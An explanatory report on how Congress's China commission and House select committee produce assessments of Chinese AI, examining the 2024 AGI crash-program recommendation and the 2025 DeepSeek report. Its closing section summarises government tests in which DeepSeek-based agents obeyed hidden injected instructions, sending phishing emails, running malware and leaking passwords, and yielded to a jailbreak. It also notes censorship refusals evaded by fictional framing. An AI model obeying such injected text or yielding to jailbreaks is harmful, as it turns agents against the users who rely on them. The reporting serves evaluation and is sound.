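# Congressional Assessments of Chinese AI: How They Are Made, How They Differ from Intelligence Estimates, and What They Change

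## Who writes Congress's assessments of Chinese AI, and how are they made?

The US Congress gets much of what it knows about foreign threats from the executive branch's intelligence agencies. An intelligence estimate is these agencies' formal judgement on a foreign question, such as how fast a rival is building missiles or what its leaders intend. Analysts write estimates under a government directive on sourcing and uncertainty, and do not recommend policy. Many estimates stay classified.

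Two congressional bodies that publish their own assessments have also written prominently about AI in China. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the Commission) is a bipartisan advisory body that reports every year. In November 2024 it urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" program to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. The House Select Committee on China (the Select Committee) consists of sitting members of the House. In April 2025 its leaders released *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report that calls the Chinese AI company DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security.

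In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, an interview with two commissioners, Michael Kuiken, who spent two decades on Capitol Hill before joining the Commission, said Congress set it up at about the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization and permanent normal trade relations. Congress approved both but wanted someone to monitor China and the executive branch. An intelligence agency is badly placed to monitor the executive branch because it is part of that branch. The other commissioner, Leland Miller, added that most of Washington works on current problems, while the Commission looks for future ones. Any voter or newspaper can also read an unclassified report, which can include recommendations to Congress.

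### The Commission

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on October 30, 2000, through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2001, the annual defense bill. The statute, as amended, requires the Commission to report by December 1 each year on the "national security implications of the bilateral trade and economic relationship" with China. Each report must cover eleven subjects, from currency policy to food safety. Artificial intelligence falls under broader subjects on the list, such as the transfer of advanced technology to China, the adequacy of U.S. export control law, and Chinese military modernization, though the statute doesn't mention it by name.

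The commissioners have wide discretion over how much to write about AI, and the amount has varied. In 2024, AI shared a chapter with other emerging technologies. None of the six hearings behind the Commission's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) had AI in its title. The *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) devotes a whole chapter to China's bid to control the "AI stack", the layers of technology that run from chips up to trained models.

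The commission has twelve members. The Republican and Democratic leaders in each chamber appoint three each, so each party's leaders fill six seats regardless of who won the last election. Members serve terms of about two years and can be reappointed. They elect their own chair and vice chair. Each member has one vote, and a majority is a quorum. The statute doesn't require unanimity, but all twelve members voted for the annual report in both 2024 and 2025.

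Commissioners must have expertise in national security and US-China relations. The Commission's *Commission Members* page for the 2026 cycle lists ten people, mostly former officials and congressional aides, along with a professor of global affairs and the head of a firm that surveys the Chinese economy. None of the short biographies describes a career in machine learning. Some describe outside roles related to AI. Kuiken, now vice chair, sits on an advisory council of Anthropic, an American AI developer with a commercial stake in how Washington treats its Chinese competitors. The Commission and the Select Committee also draw on some of the same people. Commissioner Jonathan Stivers was previously the Select Committee's Democratic staff director.

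The Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) lists a small staff of nineteen, including nine policy analysts. The analysts' titles refer to either economics and trade or security and foreign affairs, and no one's title on the staff mentions technology. Outside contractors do some of the research, and the chair and vice chair credited contracted work alongside the staff's in their 2025 transmittal letter.

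The Commission can hold hearings, administer oaths and request information directly from the Defense Department, the CIA and other agencies. The statute gives it no subpoena power, so it cannot compel companies to hand over their records. Commissioners and the relevant staff hold security clearances, and agencies share intelligence with them under procedures that protect sources and methods. Each annual report has a classified version as well as a public one. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the classified material concerns AI. In their 2024 letter, the chair and vice chair gave examples of topics from that year's classified and unclassified briefings, including Hong Kong, Taiwan and China's overhead surveillance. AI was not among the examples, but they did not present the list as complete.

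### The Select Committee

The Select Committee is much younger and works more like an ordinary committee of Congress. The House created it under then-Speaker Kevin McCarthy on January 10, 2023, through *H. Res. 11* (2023). Roll Call's *China committee eyes supply chain, biotech as Moolenaar takes helm* (2024) described the bipartisan support for it as rare in a divided chamber. Its "sole authority" was to investigate and submit policy recommendations. It cannot take up a bill, amend it or send it to the House floor, so it relies on other committees to adopt its proposals. According to Roll Call, members of other committees have come to rely on its findings when they draft legislation.

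The House has to renew the Select Committee with each new Congress, and when it did so on January 3, 2025, it changed the committee's mandate. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025) compares the two versions. In 2023 the House asked the committee to look into the Chinese Communist Party's "progress" in the economy, technology and security, and into its rivalry with the United States. In 2025 it asked for policy recommendations on "countering the economic, technological, security, and ideological threats" of the party. The new mandate takes the threat as given, where the old one left open how far China had come and how much that mattered. This makes it a poor starting point for assessing whether a particular danger is smaller than it looks.

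The Speaker may appoint up to 24 members, 11 of them in consultation with the minority leader, so the majority party keeps control. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, became chair in 2024 after Mike Gallagher left (Speaker of the House, 2025). Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois was the ranking member, or senior Democrat, at the time of the DeepSeek report. House Democratic Leader Hakeem Jeffries has since given Ro Khanna that post.

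The Select Committee has much broader investigative powers than the Commission. It can subpoena testimony and documents, and under the *Rules of the Select Committee*, the chair alone decides when to do so. The House also authorized it to study the sources and methods of the intelligence agencies, a subject that House rules otherwise reserve for the Intelligence Committee. Its reports must be unclassified but can carry a classified annex.

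The rules protect the Democratic minority in several ways. It can call at least one witness at a hearing on request. A formal committee report needs a majority vote at a meeting, with the names of those for and against on record, and any member may file a dissent. The ranking member hires and directs a separate minority staff, which keeps its own website. The two staffs answer to rival politicians and can describe the same report to the public differently.

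### The AI terms in the reports

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. American developers such as OpenAI mostly sell access to their frontier models and keep the parameters, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, on servers they control. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek's R1, the model that prompted the Select Committee's report, is open-weight. Claims about DeepSeek's app therefore may not apply to its model. The app sends what users type to the company, but people can run a downloaded copy of the model on a private machine without sending DeepSeek any data.

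Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take thousands of the best chips weeks to complete.

US policy towards Chinese AI relies heavily on that dependence on chips. Export controls are rules that require a license to sell certain goods abroad, and in October 2022 the Commerce Department extended them to advanced computing chips bound for China. The limits are based on a chip's performance. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, soon had a modified version that it could still sell to Chinese customers. Analysts cited by the Select Committee thought it was nearly as powerful as Nvidia's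 best chip at the time. Much of the later argument is about chips that fall just under the limits and the smuggling of chips that exceed them.

Distillation means training a new model on an existing model's answers so that the new one gains some of the same abilities at lower cost. Developers routinely do this with their own models. The dispute over DeepSeek is about permission, because OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use its output to build competing models.

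AGI has no settled definition, and the one in the Commission's 2024 report contains two different thresholds. It covers systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could match a competent person in every field and still perform worse than the best specialist in each. Any estimate of how close China is to AGI therefore depends on which threshold the writer uses.

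### An annual report, from hearing to vote

The commissioners choose the topics. Miller told ChinaTalk that they "drive the agenda" and that their priorities differ but partly overlap. Work on technology for the 2024 report began on February 1, 2024, and the transcript, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), shows how the process works.

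Commissioners Jacob Helberg and Michael Wessel co-chaired the hearing. According to Kuiken, every hearing has one Republican and one Democratic co-chair. Before any witness had spoken, Helberg argued that technological parity with China "means the West is losing" and that "technology dominance should be our north star". Wessel's opening remarks were more exploratory; he said "we still are only scratching the surface" of the technology question.

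Nine witnesses then testified in three panels. The first covered the risks of Chinese information technology in the United States, the second covered AI and quantum technology in the Chinese military, and the third covered China's commercial progress in several fields, including biotechnology. Five witnesses came from the research organizations RAND, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Center for a New American Security. The others were a lawyer, a cybersecurity executive, the vice chair of a federal commission on biotechnology and an executive at Govini. None came from a company that trains frontier models. Three witnesses later answered written questions, and the security company Lookout submitted a statement. Outsiders can generally add to the record. In its notice for a 2026 hearing, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2026) invited a written statement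 from any interested party.

Over the 2024 cycle, the Commission held six such hearings and heard 59 witnesses. Commissioners also travelled to Taiwan and Japan and visited three US military commands. The staff then write a first draft, largely from open sources. Kuiken, who had previously read some of the most sophisticated US intelligence, recalled marking five or ten passages in an early draft to ask where on earth the staff had found them. Miller said that staff often object when they think the evidence does not support a point. Both members are praising their own institution, so their account deserves some caution, but it fits the documents, which show that analysts research and draft while only commissioners vote.

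The commissioners approved the 2024 report with information current to October 11, and Robin Cleveland and Reva Price, the chair and vice chair, signed the letter sending it to the leaders of both chambers on November 19. The commissioners marked ten of its 32 recommendations as the most important, with the AGI program first. The letter records one unanimous vote on the whole report, which also covered the Middle East, unsafe consumer goods and Hong Kong. The vote is good evidence of bipartisan agreement on the general direction, but much weaker evidence that each of the twelve commissioners had weighed the case for an AGI crash program and found it convincing.

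### A committee report, from letter to press release

The DeepSeek report began with the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. On January 30, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, asking him to review the benefits of controlling the chips on which DeepSeek depended. The title of the Select Committee's announcement, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025), shows that they already had a remedy in mind. Eleven weeks later, their report recommended wider chip controls. That does not make the recommendation wrong, but the investigators were looking for support for a policy as well as for facts about DeepSeek.

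Their evidence came from many sources. American AI executives met with the committee, and OpenAI, a direct competitor of DeepSeek, sent a letter describing what it had found in its own records. The analytics firm SemiAnalysis supplied an estimate of DeepSeek's chips. Security companies, including Feroot Security, had tested DeepSeek's app and website. Feroot's chief executive had testified at the Commission's technology hearing the year before. The rest came from press reports, think-tank articles, Nvidia's financial filings and Chinese corporate records. Readers can trace most of this evidence through the 43 endnotes, but the OpenAI letter and the corporate records are "on file" with the committee, so readers have to rely on the committee's description of them.

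The published DeepSeek report names no drafter and records no vote. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi publicly put their names to it and released it together on April 16, 2025, and each side's staff issued its own press release that day. The report found that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation. The majority's release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), drops the qualifier and states that the model "was trained" on unlawfully obtained material, so a reporter relying on it would have come away with a firmer claim than the investigators had made. The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) keeps "likely" but omits two of the majority's listed key findings, one on censorship and one accusing Nvidia of complicity.

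The chair does not always release reports jointly. In May 2026, Moolenaar alone released a report on research security at NASA, according to the House Select Committee on China (2026).

The DeepSeek report led to another inquiry. Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025) reported that the two leaders wrote to Nvidia the day the report came out, asking for information by April 30 about customers in 11 Asian countries who had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020. Nvidia later gave the committee documents, and Moolenaar drew on them in a letter published by the House Select Committee on China that accused the company of giving DeepSeek extensive technical support.

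## What did the 2024 call for an AGI crash program rest on?

In November 2024 the Commission asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This is its best-known recommendation on AI, and it takes up less than half a page. The Manhattan Project was the US Army's secret effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. It employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and produced a working weapon in about three years.

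The commissioners attached two requests. One was for "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, so that the executive branch could hire leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress normally provides money a year at a time, and an agency usually can't promise to keep buying after that money runs out. Multiyear authority lets the agency commit to several years of purchases and promise the company a payment if the agency cancels. A large data center costs billions of dollars and takes years to pay for itself, so companies would be more willing to build one for a customer that had made this commitment.

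The other request was for a "DX Rating". Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the government can move its orders ahead of a supplier's other customers. DO-rated orders go ahead of ordinary commercial orders, and DX-rated orders go ahead of both. The Commission wanted the secretary of defense to give DX ratings to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". A chip supplier would have to fill the program's orders before those of customers such as Microsoft or Meta. But the system binds only companies in the United States, and the Commission itself noted that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all the advanced chips that Nvidia and AMD design. A DX rating would not make TSMC's factories in Taiwan produce more of them.

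The commissioners did not set a budget or deadline for the program or say which agency should run it. They also did not say how to judge whether it had succeeded, and their definition of AGI would not resolve this because it has two different thresholds. Their quantum recommendation, on the same list, is more specific and assigns the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to draw up a supply-chain roadmap.

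### What the Commission found about Chinese AI

The AGI program is the first recommendation in "U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies," the third chapter of the Commission's 2024 report. The staff drew on the February 2024 hearing, conversations with experts and many open sources. The chapter has more than 620 endnotes.

One of the Commission's key findings is that the United States and China are "neck-and-neck" in emerging technologies as a group, not in AI alone. The Commission added that each country was ahead in some of these technologies. China had a clear lead in batteries and electric vehicles, for example. On AI, the Commission wrote that China was having "mixed success", and it found the United States ahead in chips, computing power and models.

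The evidence on chips was the strongest. In August 2024, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. A Huawei executive claimed that the company's Ascend 910B chip had up to 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100 when training language models, and beat it in some other tests. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, so even by Huawei's account the Chinese chip was competing with an old product. The Commission concluded that China was unlikely to catch up at scale on its own with current technology. But it added that military and intelligence uses probably need only a fraction of the computing power that the commercial market does, so China could fall well short commercially and still have enough for its armed forces.

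The Commission reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 67 percent of the global cloud market, against roughly 8 percent for the three largest Chinese providers. It worried that this lead in computing power could be weakened, because export controls apply to the sale of a chip, but a Chinese company can rent time on the same chip in someone else's data center. Reuters had found Chinese state-linked entities renting chips this way through Amazon's cloud service and others.

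For models, the Commission cited two estimates of the capability gap. More than a dozen industry insiders and engineers told the New York Times in February 2024 that Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI. In April, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said Chinese firms were at least two years behind. These are informed impressions rather than measurements, and they were seven to nine months old when the report came out. The chapter also reports that by June 2024, analysts thought models from Baidu and Zhipu AI had matched GPT-4 on some metrics. GPT-4 was 15 months old by then, which fits a gap of around one year better than a gap of two.

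The U.S. lead in AI talent was shrinking. In 2019, 65 percent of the most elite AI researchers worked in the United States and under 3 percent in China. By 2022 the figures were 57 and 12 percent. The Commission judged that China's technology companies and surveillance network collect more data about people's behavior, while American companies have better-quality data and more varied users.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission acknowledged that its military evidence was thin. It relied partly on a study of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from April to November 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Of these, 119 appeared to relate directly to AI, with the largest share going to autonomous vehicles and only 4 percent to command and control. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, who testified at the Commission's February hearing, said that public information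 about the Chinese military fielding AI at scale "remains fairly sparse". He listed several reasons why China might miss its goals, including corruption, a shortage of trained people and the Communist Party's need for tight control.

### The missing evidence on AGI

The terms "AGI" and "artificial general intelligence" appear only in the recommendation, and not in the chapter's account of AI, which runs to about 27 pages. The Commission did document China's wish to lead in AI, describing a 2017 national plan to lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030, and a 2024 initiative, "AI+", to integrate digital technology into the wider economy. A government can pursue these goals without trying to build a machine that outperforms people at every intellectual task.

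The hearing did not supply evidence of Chinese plans to build AGI either. Neither co-chair mentioned AGI in opening it. Jacob Helberg came closest, describing AI as "a factory for intelligence" that could "solve any puzzle", but he was talking about the technology, not Chinese plans. Stokes described the Chinese military's work on AI for drones, logistics, surveillance and battlefield decisions, and expected most of the changes in the near and medium term to be "incremental and narrow".

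The commissioners also had little direct contact with the people whose intentions were in question. In July 2026, Kuiken led the Commission's first delegation to China in seven years and complained that it did not get many of the meetings it had sought, according to the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网, *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷*, 2026). The Commission had therefore not visited China for several years when it published the 2024 report.

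In 2024 the Commission did not present the case that China was pursuing AGI or answer the case that it wasn't. It could have used testimony from Hannas (2023), an analyst at Georgetown University, who had told a House subcommittee about China's progress toward AGI more than a year before the report. Other specialists disagree, including Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution, who told the Select Committee that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Their disagreement is discussed in a later section.

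### From the findings to the program

To get from the chapter to the recommendation, a reader needs an argument something like this:

1. The country that leads in AI may gain a large economic and military advantage.
2. China wants to lead and is spending heavily to do so.
3. The United States is ahead, but it could lose its lead.
4. AGI is possible within the lifetime of a government program.
5. Getting to AGI first matters more than making wide use of less capable systems.
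6. China might get there first unless Washington acts.
7. A government program would reach AGI sooner than American companies would on their own, and the gain would be worth the cost and danger.

The Commission gave evidence for the first three statements and none for the rest. It did not forecast when AGI might arrive or explain how anyone would build it. That was a serious omission in 2024, when experts disagreed widely about both.

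The need for government money is also far from obvious. The Commission reported that OpenAI, Google and Meta were already building infrastructure with tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips, and that Chinese companies mostly could not do the same. Spending has grown a great deal since then. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the Commission, cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made at least $350 billion in AI capital investments in 2025. That is about ten times the cost of the whole Manhattan Project in today's money. A public program might still help with things companies can't easily do for themselves, such as securing power supplies or protecting their models from spies, but the commissioners did not make that case.

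The chapter's analysis better supports policies other than a crash program. The staff pointed out that the government had no comprehensive authority to restrict Chinese access to American technology through the cloud. They also noted that Chinese developers were building on American open-weight models and that Washington had no policy framework for this. None of the chapter's six recommendations addresses either problem.

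The same chapter explains the basis for another of the commissioners' proposals, but it contains nothing comparable for AGI. The staff spent several pages on Chinese batteries in the American power grid and how a hostile government might disrupt them remotely. The commissioners then proposed restricting imports of batteries and other energy equipment that allow remote access. A reader may think the danger is exaggerated, but can see exactly what the proposal rests on.

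The recommendation may still be right. Commissioners may reasonably go beyond what their staff can prove, and they had access to classified briefings. But members of Congress could not have learned from the report why the country needed a crash program for AGI in particular.

### Helberg's claim and Lovely's critique

Helberg supplied one of the missing premises on the day of publication, when he told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that it was "critical that we take them extremely seriously". The report contains no such finding. As Reuters noted, Helberg was then a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir. The company sells data and AI software to the US military and might well have competed for the program's contracts. His position is a reason to want independent evidence for the claim, but it does not prove that he disbelieved it.

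In the same story, which ThePrint republished, Helberg cited faster permits for data centers as one way government and industry could work together to speed up AI. That is a much smaller proposal than a Manhattan Project, and Congress could adopt it without taking any view on AGI.

The same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely published a critique in Obsolete, *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. Lovely searched the report for AGI, found only a handful of mentions, all in the passages recommending the program, and concluded that the report contained no evidence for what Helberg had told Reuters. The chapter supports that conclusion. Lovely did not rule out that China was trying to build AGI, but asked why, if solid evidence existed, the report did not include it. Reuters had printed Helberg's statement without challenging it, and Lovely expected far more people to read that story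 than the 793-page report.

Lovely also found technical mistakes, most of which are easy to confirm. The Commission referred to "OpenAI's generative model ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed; ChatGPT came out in 2022 running on GPT-3.5. It called OpenAI "a closed model", although OpenAI is a company. It also wrote that generative models "transmit algorithms into text", which is meaningless. Lovely guessed that this was a garbled version of a definition by the consultancy McKinsey. That looks right, because a footnote nine pages later cites McKinsey and correctly describes generative AI as algorithms that can create new content, so someone on the staff understood the idea but nobody caught the bad sentence.

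Lovely is also right that the Commission confused ChatGPT, the product, with the models underneath it. The chapter refers to "U.S. models like ChatGPT" and reports test results comparing a Baidu model with "ChatGPT and GPT-4", although ChatGPT could itself run on GPT-4. But Lovely miscounted the endnotes, giving 344 for the entire report when this chapter alone has hundreds more.

The errors have little effect on the comparison with China, which comes from outside sources that did not confuse companies with models. But they suggest that no one with a technical background read the AI pages closely before twelve commissioners voted for them, even though those pages supported the Commission's top recommendation. Lovely's objection to the AGI definition matters more in practice. The recommendation would let officials or contractors choose between building something "as good as" people and building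 something that surpasses the best of them, and they could declare success much sooner under the first standard.

Lovely ends the critique by comparing the episode to the "missile gap", the false belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Lovely's evidence doesn't fully support the comparison, because the Commission never wrote that China was ahead in AI and judged in its published findings that the United States was.

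### The commissioners' defense

Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, and Michael Kuiken defended the proposal in a February interview with Axios (2025), two weeks after DeepSeek released R1. Kuiken said that everyone seemed to be heading toward AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover". The program would work through contracts with AI companies, and the commissioners had left the details to the executive branch. Kuiken noted that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program had also relied on contracts with industry. In the Manhattan Project, however, the government owned the bomb and most of the plants that produced its materials. The commissioners have not said who would own an AGI that a private company built with public money.

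Axios also asked about the danger of people losing control of such a system. Kuiken answered that most people would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government, and that there were "definitely risks along the way". This is an argument about which government should control AGI, and it doesn't apply if neither can.

Explaining how the idea began, Kuiken said, "I put this idea on the table", and told the other commissioners to assume that they could be surprised at any time by how advanced China was, rather than wait for the intelligence community to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. This probably explains why the chapter's first recommendation fits so poorly with the rest of the chapter. The staff had studied what public sources showed about Chinese AI, while the AGI program came from a commissioner who thought such evidence would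 arrive too late.

Kuiken's argument is also better than Helberg's. Helberg said that China was racing toward AGI, a claim that needs evidence. Kuiken's point was that if China were racing, the United States might not find out in time, and this has some merit. China is secretive, and Stokes had warned the Commission that it might one day achieve a breakthrough in military AI without outsiders noticing. Only two months after the report, DeepSeek's R1 surprised many people in Washington.

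The argument would work almost as well for anything China might be doing in secret. The Commission could have used it to demand a crash program in quantum computing or biotechnology. To choose among such programs, Congress would need at least a rough idea of how likely each surprise was, how bad it would be and what the program would cost if the fear turned out to be false. To reduce the uncertainty, Stokes had recommended that the government put more effort into intelligence on Chinese military AI and carry out a net assessment, a study that weighs both sides' strengths and weaknesses together. Kuiken shared Stokes's worry about surprise but wanted to act despite the uncertainty.

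Kuiken went further in May 2025, saying at an event covered by The Washington Times (2025) that China was doing better than Americans thought. "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," Kuiken said, adding that Americans should assume so "at all times". On that assumption, no evidence could show that China was behind, because whenever a Chinese model looked weak, China might be hiding a stronger one. Kuiken held up DeepSeek as the lesson, but it is an awkward example of concealment because DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model.

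Schriver told Axios that he would worry less about regulation than about complacency while "China surged ahead." He also called the timing of DeepSeek's success "quite helpful" as the new administration looked at tightening export controls. Neither commissioner cited evidence in the interview, classified or otherwise, that China had an AGI program.

### What happened to the recommendation in later reports

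The Commission appears to have let the proposal lapse. It draws up a new list of recommendations each year, so it can drop a proposal without voting to reject it.

In 2025 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a large national effort on quantum technology instead. The commissioners had visited companies and universities in southern California to learn about it, according to the transmittal letter of the Commission's 2025 report. AI had become almost an afterthought, mentioned in parentheses at the start of the Commission's case for the quantum initiative, which begins "Whoever leads in quantum (and artificial intelligence)", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

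AI was again central to the Commission's work in 2026, but the account of the competition had changed. Ngor Luong had testified at the 2024 technology hearing and later joined the Commission's staff. In the March 2026 paper, Luong repeats the Commission's definition of AGI but explains that the Chinese term often translated as AGI refers to broadly capable AI, with goals such as raising factory productivity, and does not imply human-level intelligence. Luong describes a Chinese strategy of releasing open models cheaply and using them across the economy, where factories and robots generate data that can improve the next generation. Luong leaves open whether China chose this strategy or US chip controls pushed it there. If Luong is right, the United States could reach AGI first and still lose ground in the economic use of AI, where China is trying to win.

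Kuiken's priorities had also changed by August, when the Commission published a report on China's use of data. The Commission warned that American AI companies had used most of the open internet as training data, while China was systematically collecting industrial data that no one could scrape from the web. Kuiken told Reuters that Congress should adopt a national data strategy and called this "our most important recommendation" (translated from 观察者网's report of his remarks).

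The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report followed on November 18, 2026, with 30 recommendations, ten of them marked as key. Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language article *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) identified AI, chips and data security as the report's main themes. According to the table of contents, the report's two technology chapters cover China's use of data and the AI stack.

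## What did the 2025 DeepSeek report claim, and how have its claims held up?

Liang Wenfeng founded both DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, China, and High-Flyer, an investment firm that trades by algorithm. The House Select Committee on the CCP put DeepSeek's initial funding at $420 million and noted that the two companies share a computing cluster with 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Few such models existed, and OpenAI had released the full version of the best known, o1, only in December (Nolan 2025). R1 rivaled leading American models, anyone could download it, and DeepSeek appeared to have built it cheaply. DeepSeek's app went to the top of the U.S. App Store. CTV News reported that investors sold technology stocks because they feared for the dominance of companies such as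 Nvidia. Officials in Washington also worried because a Chinese company had produced a competitive model despite more than two years of chip controls.

In *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the Select Committee attributed much of this success to copied American models and restricted American chips. It also warned that DeepSeek's users were exposing their data to the Chinese government and reading censored answers. The committee's claims about the product have held up better than its claims about DeepSeek's methods, because outsiders can test what an app or a model does much more easily than they can find out how a company built it.

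### User data and China Mobile

DeepSeek states in its privacy policy, which the committee cited, that it stores users' data in China, and a company has little reason to invent an awkward fact about itself. The data includes chat histories, device details and typing patterns. Chinese law can compel companies to share data with the authorities, but the committee gave no instance of officials obtaining an American's data from DeepSeek. In *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, Huot-Marchand (2025) reports that Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, pointed out that American AI companies also collect users' data without explaining what they do with it.

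In its main finding on data, the committee goes further and says that DeepSeek "funnels" the data through infrastructure connected to a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. That company is China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications operator that US regulators refused to let into the American market in 2019. The evidence came from Feroot Security, whose researchers found links to China Mobile in the code of DeepSeek's web login page. The committee's endnotes cite AP and ABC News stories about this work, not Feroot's own data.

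A link in a page's code shows that the page may be able to contact another company's servers. To show that it does, a researcher has to log in, record the traffic and see where it goes. The committee conceded that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed", but in the next paragraph it wrote that DeepSeek "ensures" that Americans' data travels through networks the Chinese government controls. In a January 2026 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), Moolenaar stated without the caveat that DeepSeek routes the data through infrastructure tied to a Chinese military company.

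The committee also wrote that DeepSeek sends much of its data without meaningful protection, citing a story on the technology site BGR. NowSecure, a mobile security firm, had separately reported several flaws in the iPhone app. Such flaws put users at risk, but they are weak evidence of a spying operation, because careless engineering would explain poor encryption just as well, and poor encryption lets anyone who intercepts the traffic read it, including China's rivals.

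Later government tests do not settle the China Mobile question, because they examined the model and not the app. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US standards institute NIST, says it downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own servers instead of using the company's service. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Officials can reasonably impose such a ban because of where a company is based and which laws it must obey, without establishing what route its data takes.

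### Political answers and the 85 percent figure

The House Select Committee on the CCP wrote that DeepSeek alters or suppresses its responses on politically sensitive topics "in 85% of cases". The number comes from Webster's *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, a January 2025 blog post for Promptfoo, a company whose software tests AI models for weaknesses.

Webster wrote questions on subjects that the Communist Party was likely to censor, such as Taiwanese independence and the Cultural Revolution, and used software to expand them into 1,360 prompts, about 20 per topic. R1 answered many of them with a stock patriotic statement, and in those cases it skipped its usual written reasoning. Webster therefore counted every reply without reasoning as censored, a total of 1,156 replies, or 85 percent.

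The method was sensible for a quick blog post, but the result is not a general censorship rate, because Webster chose prompts that seemed likely to trigger censorship. He said most of the ones R1 did answer weren't specific enough to China. Some prompts also asked for help with secret or illegal activity, such as funding protests inside Tibet by "clandestine methods", which an American model might refuse too. Webster promised to run the same test on American models in a later post, but the 85 percent figure came without an American comparison. The committee referred to side-by-side tests with ChatGPT and Claude but didn't say how many questions the testers asked.

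R1's replies also vary from one attempt to the next. Ars Technica's reporters tried some of the same prompts as Promptfoo, in an article reposted under Kowatek's name as *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer*. When they asked about ways to violate China's military security, R1 gave them a detailed list, whereas Promptfoo had received a stock refusal.

Part of the censorship happens in DeepSeek's app and website, outside the model. When Fortune (2025) asked about Tiananmen Square, R1 began to describe the 1989 massacre, then the service deleted the text and suggested talking about something else. The committee said this filter erases answers "before they even appear", but users could see the deletion happen. Running a downloaded copy avoids the filter but not the model's own refusals. Webster easily got around those refusals, for example by presenting the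 request as fiction, and guessed that DeepSeek had done the bare minimum to satisfy the authorities.

Much better evidence came from CAISI, which gave the same tests to three DeepSeek models and four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models. That December, CAISI reported results from a larger set of questions. Answers from R1-0528, an updated R1, agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese. The model was the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

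The 26 percent figure doesn't contradict the 85 percent figure, because Webster counted missing reasoning and CAISI measured how far answers agreed with the party. CAISI's measure is closer to the covert manipulation the committee alleged. Most readers can recognize a patriotic stock reply, but they may not notice a false claim in an otherwise ordinary answer. CAISI is not disinterested, since it is part of the Commerce Department and Lutnick used the results to announce that "American AI dominates". But it compared models from both countries on the same questions, which Webster had not done.

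### Security flaws in the model

CAISI also found security problems that the committee had not examined. One involved AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as email. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it will read, such as a message or document. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

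The hijacking result is more worrying for ordinary users. Anyone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can remove its safeguards anyway, but a hijacked agent harms someone who has done nothing wrong. These flaws are not inherent in Chinese models. In July 2026, CAISI found that publicly available attacks never succeeded in hijacking GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The 2025 results also may not describe DeepSeek's current products. CAISI (2026) evaluated the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro in April but reported only capabilities and cost.

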